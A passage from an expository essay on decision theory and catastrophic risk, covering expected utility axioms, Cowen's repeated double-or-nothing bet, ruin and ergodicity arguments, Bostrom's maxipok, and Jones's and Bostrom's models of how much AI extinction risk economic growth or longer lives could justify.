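Continuity rules out treating extinction as infinitely bad. In the three-option example, forgoing the technology has a value of 40 for certain, the best outcome has a value of 100 and extinction has a value of 0. A government that obeys the axiom must accept some chance of extinction in exchange for a chance of the best outcome. With these values it would accept any chance of extinction below 60 per cent, since a 40 per cent chance of the best outcome has an expected value of 40, whereas a government that follows maximin would refuse even a one-in-a-trillion chance.

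The choice between deploying and delaying illustrates what independence rules out. Both options end in extinction if the danger is unfixable, which has a 4 per cent chance. If the government ruled out an unfixable danger, delaying would guarantee 92, while deploying would give a 93.75 per cent chance of 100 and a 6.25 per cent chance of extinction. Many people would take the guarantee. With the 4 per cent chance restored, neither option guarantees survival, and some of the same people might decide that they may as well try for 100. This switch violates independence, because the 4 per cent chance of extinction is the same for both options. The French economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s that people often make such switches when the prizes are sums of money.

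Defenders of independence point out that a government that switches would be inconsistent. It plans to deploy, but will want to delay if it learns that the danger is fixable. It also knows in advance that its choice matters only in that case, since an unfixable danger ends in extinction whatever it does. Critics reply that a guarantee of survival has a value of its own, which is lost if there is any chance of extinction. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is one of the rules that drop independence for this kind of reason.

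The axioms guarantee that some set of utilities fits a person's choices, but not that these utilities measure how good the outcomes are or rise in proportion to the number of lives. Someone can satisfy all four axioms and still refuse an even gamble between extinction and a doubled population, if their utility function is concave, so that the second eight billion people add less utility than the first.

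### Adding up individuals

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi extended the argument from one person to a society. His aggregation theorem assumes that every member's preferences satisfy the axioms, that society's ranking of policies does too, and that society is indifferent between two policies whenever all its members are. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If the weights are equal, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total utility.

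The theorem rules out a special aversion to everyone dying together. If one policy has a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody, and another is certain to kill 1 per cent of the population, chosen by lottery, each person faces the same 1 per cent risk under both. If people care only about their own survival, they are indifferent between the two policies, so society must be indifferent too.

Most people would find the first policy much worse, and one good reason is that it also prevents all later generations from existing. But Harsanyi assumed a fixed population. Extending the theorem to people who may never exist takes further assumptions about the value of creating them, so the theorem does not by itself account for what may be the largest loss in an extinction. Amartya Sen also objected that the numbers in the theorem represent preferences between gambles and need not measure anyone's welfare.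 If Sen is right, their sum does not show which society is better off.

### A series that ends

The long-run argument for expected value suits an insurer with thousands of policies, because later gains can make up for losses. Extinction allows no later gains. The results also don't even out across the thousands of different decisions that affect the risk. Suppose 1,000 projects each cut the chance of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point, so that together they cut it from 10 per cent to 9. Their effects on the probability add up as the long-run argument predicts, but humanity survives or dies only once, and there is only a 1 per cent chance that the projects change which happens. Someone who wants to maximise expected value in such a case has to rely on the axioms, which apply to a single choice as much as to a series.

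### Double or nothing

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen put a bet of this kind to Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give away most of his fortune. The bet has a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49 per cent chance of making everything disappear. Its expected value is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths, slightly more than the one Earth at stake. A winner can play again, staking everything they have.

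| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten rounds the expected value is 22 per cent higher than at the start, but the chance of survival is about one in 840. All of the expected value comes from the case of survival, in which there are 1,024 Earths.

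In the Conversations with Tyler transcript *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Cowen first asked whether a follower of Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism should be risk-neutral about social welfare. "Yes, that I feel very strongly about," Bankman-Fried answered. For the bet, he wanted to assume that the two Earths could not interact, since people from the first might otherwise have settled the second anyway. He also asked how anyone would know these were the real odds, but agreed to consider the pure hypothetical. Cowen asked whether repeated play would "St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence". The St Petersburg paradox, which Nicolas Bernoulli posed in 1713, concerns a game with an infinite expected payout that almost always pays very little. Bankman-Fried replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

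FTX collapsed ten months later, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. Cowen's blog quoted the exchange again in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024). The fraud is weak evidence against risk neutrality as a theory, because taking customers' money may well have been a bad choice even by expected value. The arithmetic of the bet is a more serious problem for the theory.

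Each further round raises the expected value by 2 per cent, so a plan to play eleven rounds beats a plan to play ten, and no number of rounds is best. But someone who accepts every round is certain to lose everything eventually. Maximising expected value at each round therefore leads to a plan with an expected value of zero, which is the lowest possible and worse than not playing.

A defender can answer that nobody could go on doubling for ever. If the universe has room for only 1,024 Earths, there is nothing to win in the eleventh round, and a risk-neutral player stops after ten. This removes the contradiction, but the player has still accepted a 99.88 per cent chance of extinction over the ten rounds. Avoiding that result requires valuing the extra Earths differently. Someone who values a second Earth at less than 96 per cent of the first, for example, will refuse to play even once.

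### Ruin as an infinite loss

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb and colleagues argue that cost-benefit analysis does not apply to ruin, meaning a loss that a system cannot recover from. One of their reasons is that if it is reasonable to run a tiny risk of ruin once, it seems just as reasonable to run it again, and enough repetitions make ruin certain. With a risk of one in 10,000 each time, the chance of ruin is 63 per cent after 10,000 exposures and over 99 per cent after 50,000. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

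Repeated risks make ruin certain if they stay at a similar level, but not if they shrink quickly enough. If the first exposure carries a risk of one in 10,000 and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never reaches two in 10,000. A society that turns down every dangerous technology still faces a risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes every century, so ruin would be inevitable for it too, though probably much later. A technology that could deflect asteroids might postpone ruin even if it carried some risk of its own. The repetition argument is strongest against a policy of judging each risk alone and ignoring how many more will follow.

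Taleb and colleagues' other reason is that ruin does infinite harm. They measure harm by the amount of destruction multiplied by how long it lasts, and ruin lasts for ever. Even a tiny probability of ruin therefore outweighs any finite gain. They restrict this argument to threats that could spread across the whole world, and leave other risks to ordinary analysis.

A government that treats ruin as infinitely costly will struggle to choose between two options that both carry some chance of it, because both have an infinite expected cost. In the three-option example, it could not prefer delay to deployment, although delay is safer. Also, if a harm that lasts for ever is infinite, an improvement that lasts for ever should be too, but Taleb and colleagues call the potential gains "necessarily finite". They say that some risks are practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural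 variations. That helps with natural threats, subject to the earlier caution about inferring safety from survival, but it doesn't help a government choose between two untried technologies.

### Averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters objects to averaging over possible outcomes. In his standard example, a fair coin raises a gambler's wealth by 50 per cent on heads and cuts it by 40 per cent on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, a stake of $100 has an expected value of about $13,000 and a median of about 52 cents. A few extremely lucky gamblers account for the difference.

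Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, argue that expected values are meaningful only when there is an actual group of gamblers or when the average over possible outcomes equals the average over time, a property called ergodicity. Neither condition holds for a single gambler whose gains and losses compound from round to round, so that gambler should compare gambles by how fast wealth grows over time.

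This is closer to expected utility theory than it sounds. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) shows that maximising growth over time is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth when gains and losses multiply wealth, and the same as maximising expected wealth when they add to it. Peters and Adamou therefore keep the expected utility formula but derive the utility function from a person's circumstances, whereas economists usually treat it as a matter of taste.

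Under the growth rule, a bettor should never take Cowen's bet. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of losing everything makes the expected growth rate minus infinity, however good the odds. The same bettor would accept these odds if they could choose the size of the stake. The Kelly criterion, a formula from the 1950s for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest, gives a stake of 2 per cent of one's wealth on each round of an even-money bet with a 51 per cent chance of winning, but Cowen's bet requires a stake of 100 per cent. In the three-option example, someone who treated the values as wealth and maximised growth would forgo the technology, just as a maximin government would.

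Economists have objected strongly. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about time. It applies to a single choice by a single person, and the average can be a sensible guide even if nobody receives it. Deciding under uncertainty involves imagining outcomes that will never happen. In their view, only Peters's theory needs an assumption about ergodicity.

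They also give a counterexample. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. Process A divides their wealth by 1,000 in every round, leaving them with a tiny fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies their wealth by 10 in each round, except for a one in 10,000 chance that it multiplies it by 10^(−200,000). Under B, their chance of ending up with $10 million is above 99.9 per cent. But the average logarithm (to base 10) is −3 per round for A and about −19 for B, so a growth maximiser must choose A, which almost nobody would do. The growth rule has the same flaw as the argument from infinite harm, since it can require someone to accept a near-total loss for certain to avoid a remote chance of ruin.

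Peters and Adamou cite experiments in which people's apparent attitude to risk changed when the gambles multiplied wealth instead of adding to it. Doctor and colleagues suggest that multiplicative gambles are harder to work out, which would make people more cautious anyway. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) objects that Peters never defines the economic question the theory is meant to answer. In *Self-fulfilling prophecies, quasi-non-ergodicity and wealth inequality*, Bouchaud and Farmer reject parts of Peters's critique but believe that a failure of ergodicity helps explain why wealth is so unequal.

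For a choice about extinction, the economists' argument is stronger than Peters's. His criterion picks the process that will almost certainly be ahead after a long enough time, and the long-run defence of expected value also needs a long series of bets. Neither argument therefore applies to a decision that humanity makes only once and may not survive. Peters's example does show that a bet can have a high expected value and still be almost certain to lose, but one can see this from the whole distribution of outcomes without giving up expected utility.

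### Caution without an aversion to risk

Someone who maximises expected value over a lifetime of choices is less reckless than the double-or-nothing bet suggests. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) models a planner who makes a series of decisions, which a catastrophe can end. The planner is risk-neutral, so each gain or loss counts in proportion to its size. The only complication is that the planner also considers everything that could happen afterwards.

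In one version, the planner stands some number of steps from the catastrophe. A safe action moves one step away. A risky action has a 65 per cent chance of moving 24 steps away and otherwise moves 30 steps closer, for an average gain of 5.1 steps. The risky action is always better if only the next move counts. But the best policy is to play safe whenever a single loss would bring catastrophe, even if that means taking the safe action for 30 turns before the first gamble. The planner is careful because such a loss would destroy the value of all the later rounds.

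The result reverses when the planner's position is getting worse. In another version, the safe action loses 16 steps each turn, while the risky action has a 40 per cent chance of gaining 30 steps and otherwise loses 50, an average loss of 18. Playing safe loses less on average but only delays ruin, so the best policy close to the catastrophe is to gamble. In all 69 declining settings that Chen tested, the planner gambled when closest to catastrophe. Baum's sick gambler and Bostrom's heart patient illustrate the same reasoning. Two risk-neutral people can disagree about a dangerous technology because one thinks humanity is safe without it and the other thinks humanity is already in decline.

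*Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar effect among bettors who maximise growth. With a 55 per cent chance of winning an even-money bet, the Kelly stake is 10 per cent of wealth. If falling below some threshold ends the betting and leaves the bettor with only a fraction of the threshold's value, the best stake is smaller, and close to the threshold it is far smaller. An observer who did not know about the threshold would mistake this for a strong dislike of risk. But people have less reason to avoid ruin when they do not bear all of the loss, so a bettor just above the threshold can sometimes do best by staking more than the Kelly amount. For example, if betting stops at 100 but the bettor then keeps 90, a loss that would have taken their wealth from 105 to about 82 leaves them with 90 instead.

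These models don't give the player in Cowen's game a reason to stop. Chen's planner becomes cautious because the next gamble offers little compared with the future it puts at risk, and because moving further from ruin makes later gambles safer. In Cowen's game, winning doubles the whole future, and the chance of losing everything is 49 per cent however many Earths the player has.

### The size of the future

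Most real risks are more like Chen's than Cowen's, because the possible gains are small compared with what extinction would destroy. Expected value therefore became an argument for preventing extinction. In 2003 Bostrom considered utilitarians who care about total welfare and are neutral about risk. If civilisation could last for billions of years, a delay in technological progress would reduce total welfare by a tiny share, while an existential catastrophe would eliminate nearly all of it. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes his conclusion that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for these utilitarians.

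Bostrom's 2013 paper gives a deliberately low estimate of the number of future lives at stake. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, that number is 10¹⁶. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Critics see such results as a step towards fanaticism, because a change in probability too small to detect outweighs large and certain benefits.

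The same reasoning changes the result of the three-option example. Subtracting 8 points for waiting might be fair if only people now alive count. But if the values cover a billion years and testing takes ten years, waiting loses almost nothing. Delay then has an expected value of about 96, compared with 90 for deploying now, so a risk-neutral government delays.

### Maxipok

Bostrom turned this conclusion into a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Despite the similar name, it differs from maximin, which compares options by their worst possible outcomes and ignores how probable those outcomes are. Under maxipok only the probability of catastrophe matters, so all outcomes that avoid catastrophe count as equally good and all catastrophes as equally bad.

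If a government had to choose between deploying now and delaying, maximin would give it no reason to prefer either, because extinction is possible both ways. Under maxipok it would delay, because delaying gives a 96 per cent chance of an OK outcome and deploying now gives 90 per cent. Bostrom notes in his 2013 paper that nobody can remove existential risk entirely, so the worst case is extinction whatever people do. Under maximin, people should then choose whatever is most enjoyable on the assumption that extinction is near, which Bostrom compares to partying as if there were no tomorrow.

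When forgoing the technology is an option, a small change in the definition of an OK outcome can change what maxipok recommends. If a future worth 40 counts as OK, forgoing the technology has a 100 per cent chance of an OK outcome and ranks first. If that future counts as an existential catastrophe because it is permanently stunted, forgoing the technology has no chance of an OK outcome and ranks last, and delay ranks first.

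MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Against Maxipok* that following Maxipok can make the future worse. In their main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable for the rest of time. Maxipok favours the world government. But if the best future is worth 100, the expected value is 95 with the world government and 99 (0.99 × 100) without it.

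The full paper, *Beyond Existential Risk*, splits the effect of any action into two parts. One comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and the other from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Maxipok counts only the first part. For the world government, the first part is a gain of 1 and the second is a loss of 5.

Ignoring the second part would be harmless if nearly all possible futures were either very good or nearly worthless, and if nothing people did could produce one in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it. The first is that any civilisation that survives may gradually approach the best society. They answer that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. The second is that value may have an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would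 nearly reach. But even if it does, there seems to be no limit to how bad things can get, and some terrible futures would be far worse than others. The third is that the best uses of resources may be thousands of times better than ordinary ones, so that any future not devoted to them is almost worthless by comparison. They are undecided about this, but point out that different groups could control different parts of space. If half the resources went to the best uses, the future would have about half its potential value.

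MacAskill and Assadi think extinction may not be the only event with permanent effects. Dictatorships and constitutions usually fade, but they think artificial general intelligence could enforce a set of laws indefinitely by restoring itself from copies whenever its goals drifted. They consider some such permanent arrangement at least as likely this century as extinction. They recommend working on any event whose handling could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent, whether or not it threatens survival.

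Defenders of maxipok have several replies. Bostrom offered it as at best a rule of thumb, so one bad result does not refute it, and it has to be compared with other rules that people could actually follow. *Beyond Existential Risk* tests a much stronger claim, that in the most important decisions any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. People could know that this claim is false and still not know how to find the better actions. A weaker form of Dichotomy may also be enough to support maxipok. If most of the ways humanity could lock in a bad future would destroy more than nine-tenths of the future's value, they already count as existential catastrophes, and preventing them is part of following maxipok. And if space ends up divided among a vast number of groups, the good and the bad may average out, leaving most futures in which humanity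 survives about equally valuable.

These replies make maxipok more useful in practice, but anyone who gives them also concedes that it should be judged by expected value. When someone can estimate both the change in risk and the change in the value of the future, as in the world government case, they have no reason to ignore the change in value. The best case for the simpler rule may be political. Rival countries might agree not to end the world, but agreeing on which values should shape the far future looks much harder. Even so, a treaty strong enough to prevent extinction may need institutions that settle some of those questions about values anyway.

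## Setting how much risk a large benefit can justify

Someone who maximises expected utility may refuse Cowen's bet or accept much worse odds, depending on how much utility they attach to the prize. Suppose a technology kills everyone with probability x and otherwise succeeds. If extinction has a utility of 0, using the technology is better than doing without it when

(1 − x) × u(success) > u(now)

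or, rearranged, when

x < 1 − u(now) / u(success)

The right-hand side is the cut-off, the largest risk of extinction that the benefit can justify. The cut-off is 50 per cent if success would double utility, and about 9 per cent if success would raise it by a tenth. The formula does not specify what counts as a gain, which could be income, years of life or something else. Nor does it specify the curvature, which is how quickly the utility added by each further gain declines.

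### Curvature in the three-option example

The earlier calculations treated the values from 0 to 100 in the three-option example as utilities. Suppose they instead measure an amount of something good, such as years of healthy life, and that utility is the square root of that amount. The utilities are then 10 for an outcome of 100, 9.59 for 92, 6.32 for 40 and still 0 for extinction. The expected utilities are 0.90 × 10 = 9.0 for deploying now, 0.96 × 9.59 = 9.2 for delaying and 6.3 for forgoing the technology.

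The government now delays, although the probabilities and outcomes are the same as before. Waiting reduces the amount of the good thing by 8 per cent but utility by only 4 per cent, while extinction still eliminates both. The square root belongs to a family of functions in which utility is proportional to the amount raised to the power 1 − η. The curvature, η, is 0.5 for the square root. In this example, delay becomes better than deployment once the curvature exceeds about 0.23, and forgoing the technology becomes better than delay once it exceeds about 0.95.

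Taking the square root would be a mistake if the figures were already utilities, because it would count curvature twice. If a government has decided that 92 is worth 92 per cent as much as 100 when choosing between gambles, it has already allowed for curvature.

### Economic growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses this kind of comparison to ask when faster growth from AI would be worth a risk of extinction. Let c be consumption per person as a multiple of today's. Jones's utility function is

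u(c) = ū + c^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

or ū + log c when the curvature is exactly 1. The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead, which has a utility of 0. Jones sets it using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would together pay to prevent one expected death. The usual American figure of about $10 million implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's annual consumption. That gives present life a utility of 6, whatever the curvature.

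For example, at a curvature of 2, ū has to be 7, and utility is 7 − 1/c. If consumption rises tenfold, utility rises from 6 to 6.9, so the cut-off is 1 − 6/6.9, or 13 per cent.

| Curvature | Utility now | Utility with ten times the consumption | Cut-off | Cut-off with unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 | 8.30 | 28% | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.495 | 7.6% | 7.7% |

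With logarithmic utility, every tenfold rise in consumption adds the same 2.3 units, so enough growth can justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing. Utility can never exceed 7 at a curvature of 2, or 6.5 at a curvature of 3. Ten times today's consumption already brings utility close to these limits, so unlimited wealth hardly raises the cut-offs for acceptable risk.

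In Jones's first model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent annual risk of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as the growth rate exceeds the annual risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, and the planner stops when it reaches 10. With logarithmic utility this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction is one in three. If the utility function has a curvature of 2, it takes four and a half years, by which time consumption has risen 57 per cent and the cumulative risk is 4 per cent.

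If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the planner should never switch the AI on at any of these curvatures, because 2 per cent times 6 is 12 per cent, which is more than 10 per cent. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and both are well within the range of expert opinion. Even people who agree on the curvature could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

People with different incomes could also disagree about whether to switch on the AI. At a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. With a 2 per cent annual risk, that person would want the AI switched on, while the average American would not.

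In this model, growth stops whenever the AI is off, which overstates the benefit of running it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden 2024), a commentary on the paper, adds ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year. With nearly logarithmic utility and a 1 per cent annual risk, this cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15.

Houlden also tests a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause raises welfare only when curvature is low and either the planner discounts the future lightly or the pause achieves the larger reduction. A planner with high curvature, though more cautious, gains little from making each year safer because they would run the AI only briefly anyway. Houlden later found an error in the code for a further exercise on the best length of pause, and correcting it revealed optimal pauses that the original had missed.

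### Why longer lives justify larger risks

In Jones's second model, the planner chooses once between adopting AI permanently, with a one-time risk of extinction, and continuing with 2 per cent growth. If AI raises growth to 10 per cent, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 35 per cent when utility is almost logarithmic, 4.9 per cent at a curvature of 2 and 1.9 per cent at 3. Even if AI brought unlimited consumption immediately, the cut-offs at curvatures of 2 and 3 would rise only to 7.1 and 2.6 per cent. These are lower than the 14 and 7.7 per cent in the table because ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of the gain without the risk.

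Suppose AI also halves the death rate, from 1 per cent a year to 0.5, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. With 10 per cent growth, the cut-off rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent at a curvature of 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent at 3. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk. More consumption can raise the utility of each year of life only up to a ceiling, while a longer life adds more years at full utility.

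In the simplest case, a fixed number of people are born each year, nobody discounts the future, and consumption never changes. Doubling the length of life then doubles total utility and justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent. Jones's main calculation discounts the future by 1 per cent a year on top of the death rate. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent therefore lowers the combined rate from 2 to 1.5 per cent. This makes the future worth a third more, so the largest justifiable risk is 25 per cent before counting any rise in consumption.

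Caring more about the distant future can therefore raise or lower the cut-off. With unlimited consumption and a curvature of 2, a much lower discount rate reduces the cut-off from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not lengthen lives, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI does lengthen lives, the same change raises the cut-off from 30 to 91 per cent. Part of that increase comes from extra people, because Jones holds the birth rate constant and a lower death rate then makes the population grow faster for ever. Someone who does not think that adding people makes the world better should give the 91 per cent figure little weight.

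### Forty years against 1,400

Longer life accounts for most of the gain in Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence, which counts only people now alive. Bostrom puts their average remaining life at 40 years. After a successful launch, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If each year counts equally, launching immediately is better than never launching when

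(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97 per cent. The result depends on an enormous extension of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

Bostrom then relaxes the assumption that each year counts equally. The table applies his formulas to the same choice between launching now and never launching, adding one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Value without superintelligence | Value if the launch succeeds | Cut-off |
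|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44% |
| Life also twice as good after success | 18.2 | 65.1 | 72% |
| Curvature of 0.26 as well | 8.6 | 22.0 | 61% |

Discounting makes by far the largest difference. A rate of 3 per cent makes all but the first century of the 1,400 years almost worthless. This rate represents a pure preference for having good things sooner, because Bostrom's model already counts deaths separately, and the chance of dying first is the reason economists often give for discounting later benefits. People who lack that preference have no reason to use the rate.

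The curvature of 0.26 comes from health economists' studies of how people value longer lives. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. With this curvature, doubling remaining lifespan multiplies its utility by only 1.67, so the largest acceptable chance of death is 40 per cent. If remaining lifespan would instead rise from 40 to 1,400 years, without discounting, the same curvature lowers the largest acceptable chance of death only from 97 to 93 per cent.

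Jones's curvature of 2 or 3 describes how quickly extra consumption within a year loses value, while Bostrom's curvature describes how quickly extra years of life lose value. In Jones's model, extra years lose value only through discounting. Bostrom's lower figure therefore does not mean that he assumes much less caution than Jones.

### Waiting for a safer launch

A choice between now and never leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is to wait until the technology is safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, people die at a rate of 2.5 per cent a year before the launch, and safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

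(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk is falling. If the risk starts below this level, the best time is immediately. This model does not discount the future, and every year of life counts equally.

The formula gives the longest waits when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. Suppose the initial risk is 50 per cent. If research reduces it by 10 per cent of its current level each year, the best wait is 9.4 years, with a launch at a risk of 19 per cent. If research halves the risk every year, the best wait is only 3.9 years, because the risk soon becomes small. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, waiting loses more lives than it saves, so it is best to launch at once, with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone.

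Discounting at 3 per cent lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years because it reduces the present value of the benefit. If life after success is also twice as good, people lose more by waiting, and the best delay falls to 6.7 years. Adding the curvature of 0.26 raises it to 8.4 years. These changes are modest compared with the changes in the cut-offs.

Safety research is unlikely to progress steadily, however. Bostrom expects it to move fastest just after a system capable of general intelligence exists, when researchers can study the system itself and use it in their work, and to bring smaller gains later. Under these assumptions, he argues, the best policy is often "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

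In another version, the finished system's initial risk is unknown and could be anything from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail it. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Such tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

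The best date also differs from person to person. Old and seriously ill people may not survive a delay, and people whose lives are bad have less to lose, so Bostrom thinks both groups should generally prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore bring the date forward. But a treatment for ageing that did not require superintelligence would greatly reduce the harm of waiting and could justify a far longer delay.

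Bostrom doesn't claim that these calculations settle whether governments should impose a pause. A badly designed pause might move the work to secret military projects, let computing power build up so that progress is more sudden when the work resumes, or become permanent. A race is dangerous too, so these risks count against particular kinds of pause more than against waiting itself.

### Objections to counting expected years of life

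Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, so his results can't show what someone who values those interests should do. A related objection concerns a footnote where he says his probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. One critic argued to Bostrom that almost everyone would find the second deal horrible, and that the first is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about later generations, because under the second the surviving 3 per cent could have descendants.

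Bostrom answered that he had not called a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The figure is only the risk below which launching raises life expectancy in his simplest model, and the later models add considerations that the simplest one omits. He also suggested that killing people by lottery might be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers were the same. A lottery gives everyone the same chance but produces very unequal results, which some people think is bad in itself.

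These replies show that the 97 per cent is not a recommendation, but the equivalence remains, and it holds at lower risks too. In the basic timing model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its level each year, the best launch date still carries a risk of 32 per cent. Jones's planner also treats the two kinds of risk alike, as Harsanyi's theorem requires when people care only about their own survival. Jones acknowledges that many people don't think the two are equally bad, and that their view could lead to lower cut-offs. More curvature in each person's utility would not capture that view, because the two risks would still count equally.

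Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation has little to do with what people want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but he suggests that older people's concern for the young and younger people's concern for the old may roughly cancel out. This leaves out concern for people not yet born and any wish that humanity should continue.

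Häggström also thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. An economist could account for people's wider preferences by changing the utilities, but consent is a separate requirement, because someone may have the right to refuse an operation even if they would benefit from it in expectation. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery leaves out the fact that the patient normally decides. A single developer or government might decide on everyone's behalf to go ahead with a launch that puts them all at risk.

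### How much to spend on reducing the risk

The same figures for the value of life also imply how much people should give up to reduce a risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks what share of national income should go towards making it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of American output per person, which is about $85,000, even if future generations are given no weight.

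The best amount to spend is lower than that, because spending might not remove the risk. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent over the next decade if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's output would remove half of the removable part. With a curvature of 2, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent.

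That is a very large sacrifice for a third of a percentage point. It comes out as worthwhile because removing the half of the risk that can be removed would be worth about 60 per cent of a year's output, and under Jones's assumptions the first dollar spent on safety buys a reduction in risk worth about three dollars. Later dollars buy less. If safety work were only a fifth as effective, the first dollar would buy a reduction worth about 60 cents, so it would be best to spend nothing.

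Nobody knows how effective such spending would be, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The simulations varied the risk from 0 to 2 per cent, the share of that risk that could be removed from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. They also varied the effectiveness of spending and the time until the danger arrived.

| Assumptions | Average best spending, as a share of output | Simulations where the best spending is zero | Simulations where it is at least 1% |
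|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Some weight on future generations | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Only people now alive count, but the risk may be as high as 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they aren't the probabilities that each policy is right. The simulations treat highly effective and almost useless safety spending as equally likely, without evidence about what such large sums could buy. Results also vary widely around the average of 8.1 per cent, and a third of the simulations justify no spending at all. The exercise does show that even a selfish population could have good reason to spend heavily on reducing a 1 per cent risk, if the spending is effective.

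One per cent of American output is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of its output as people limited their activities to avoid a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. He concedes there is little reason to think this response was the right size.

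Spending on asteroid defence is a less encouraging comparison, because it implies a much lower value of life than Jones uses. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), a published comment on Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier calculates the value of life that would explain what the United States has spent. She counts both asteroids that could end civilisation and smaller ones that might hit the country, and puts the combined risk of devastation at about 2.4 in a million per year. She guesses that American efforts, including a successful test in 2022 that changed an asteroid's path, have halved this risk. Over ten years that would save about 4,100 American lives in expectation, at a total cost of $3 billion by her generous estimate. The implied value is about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

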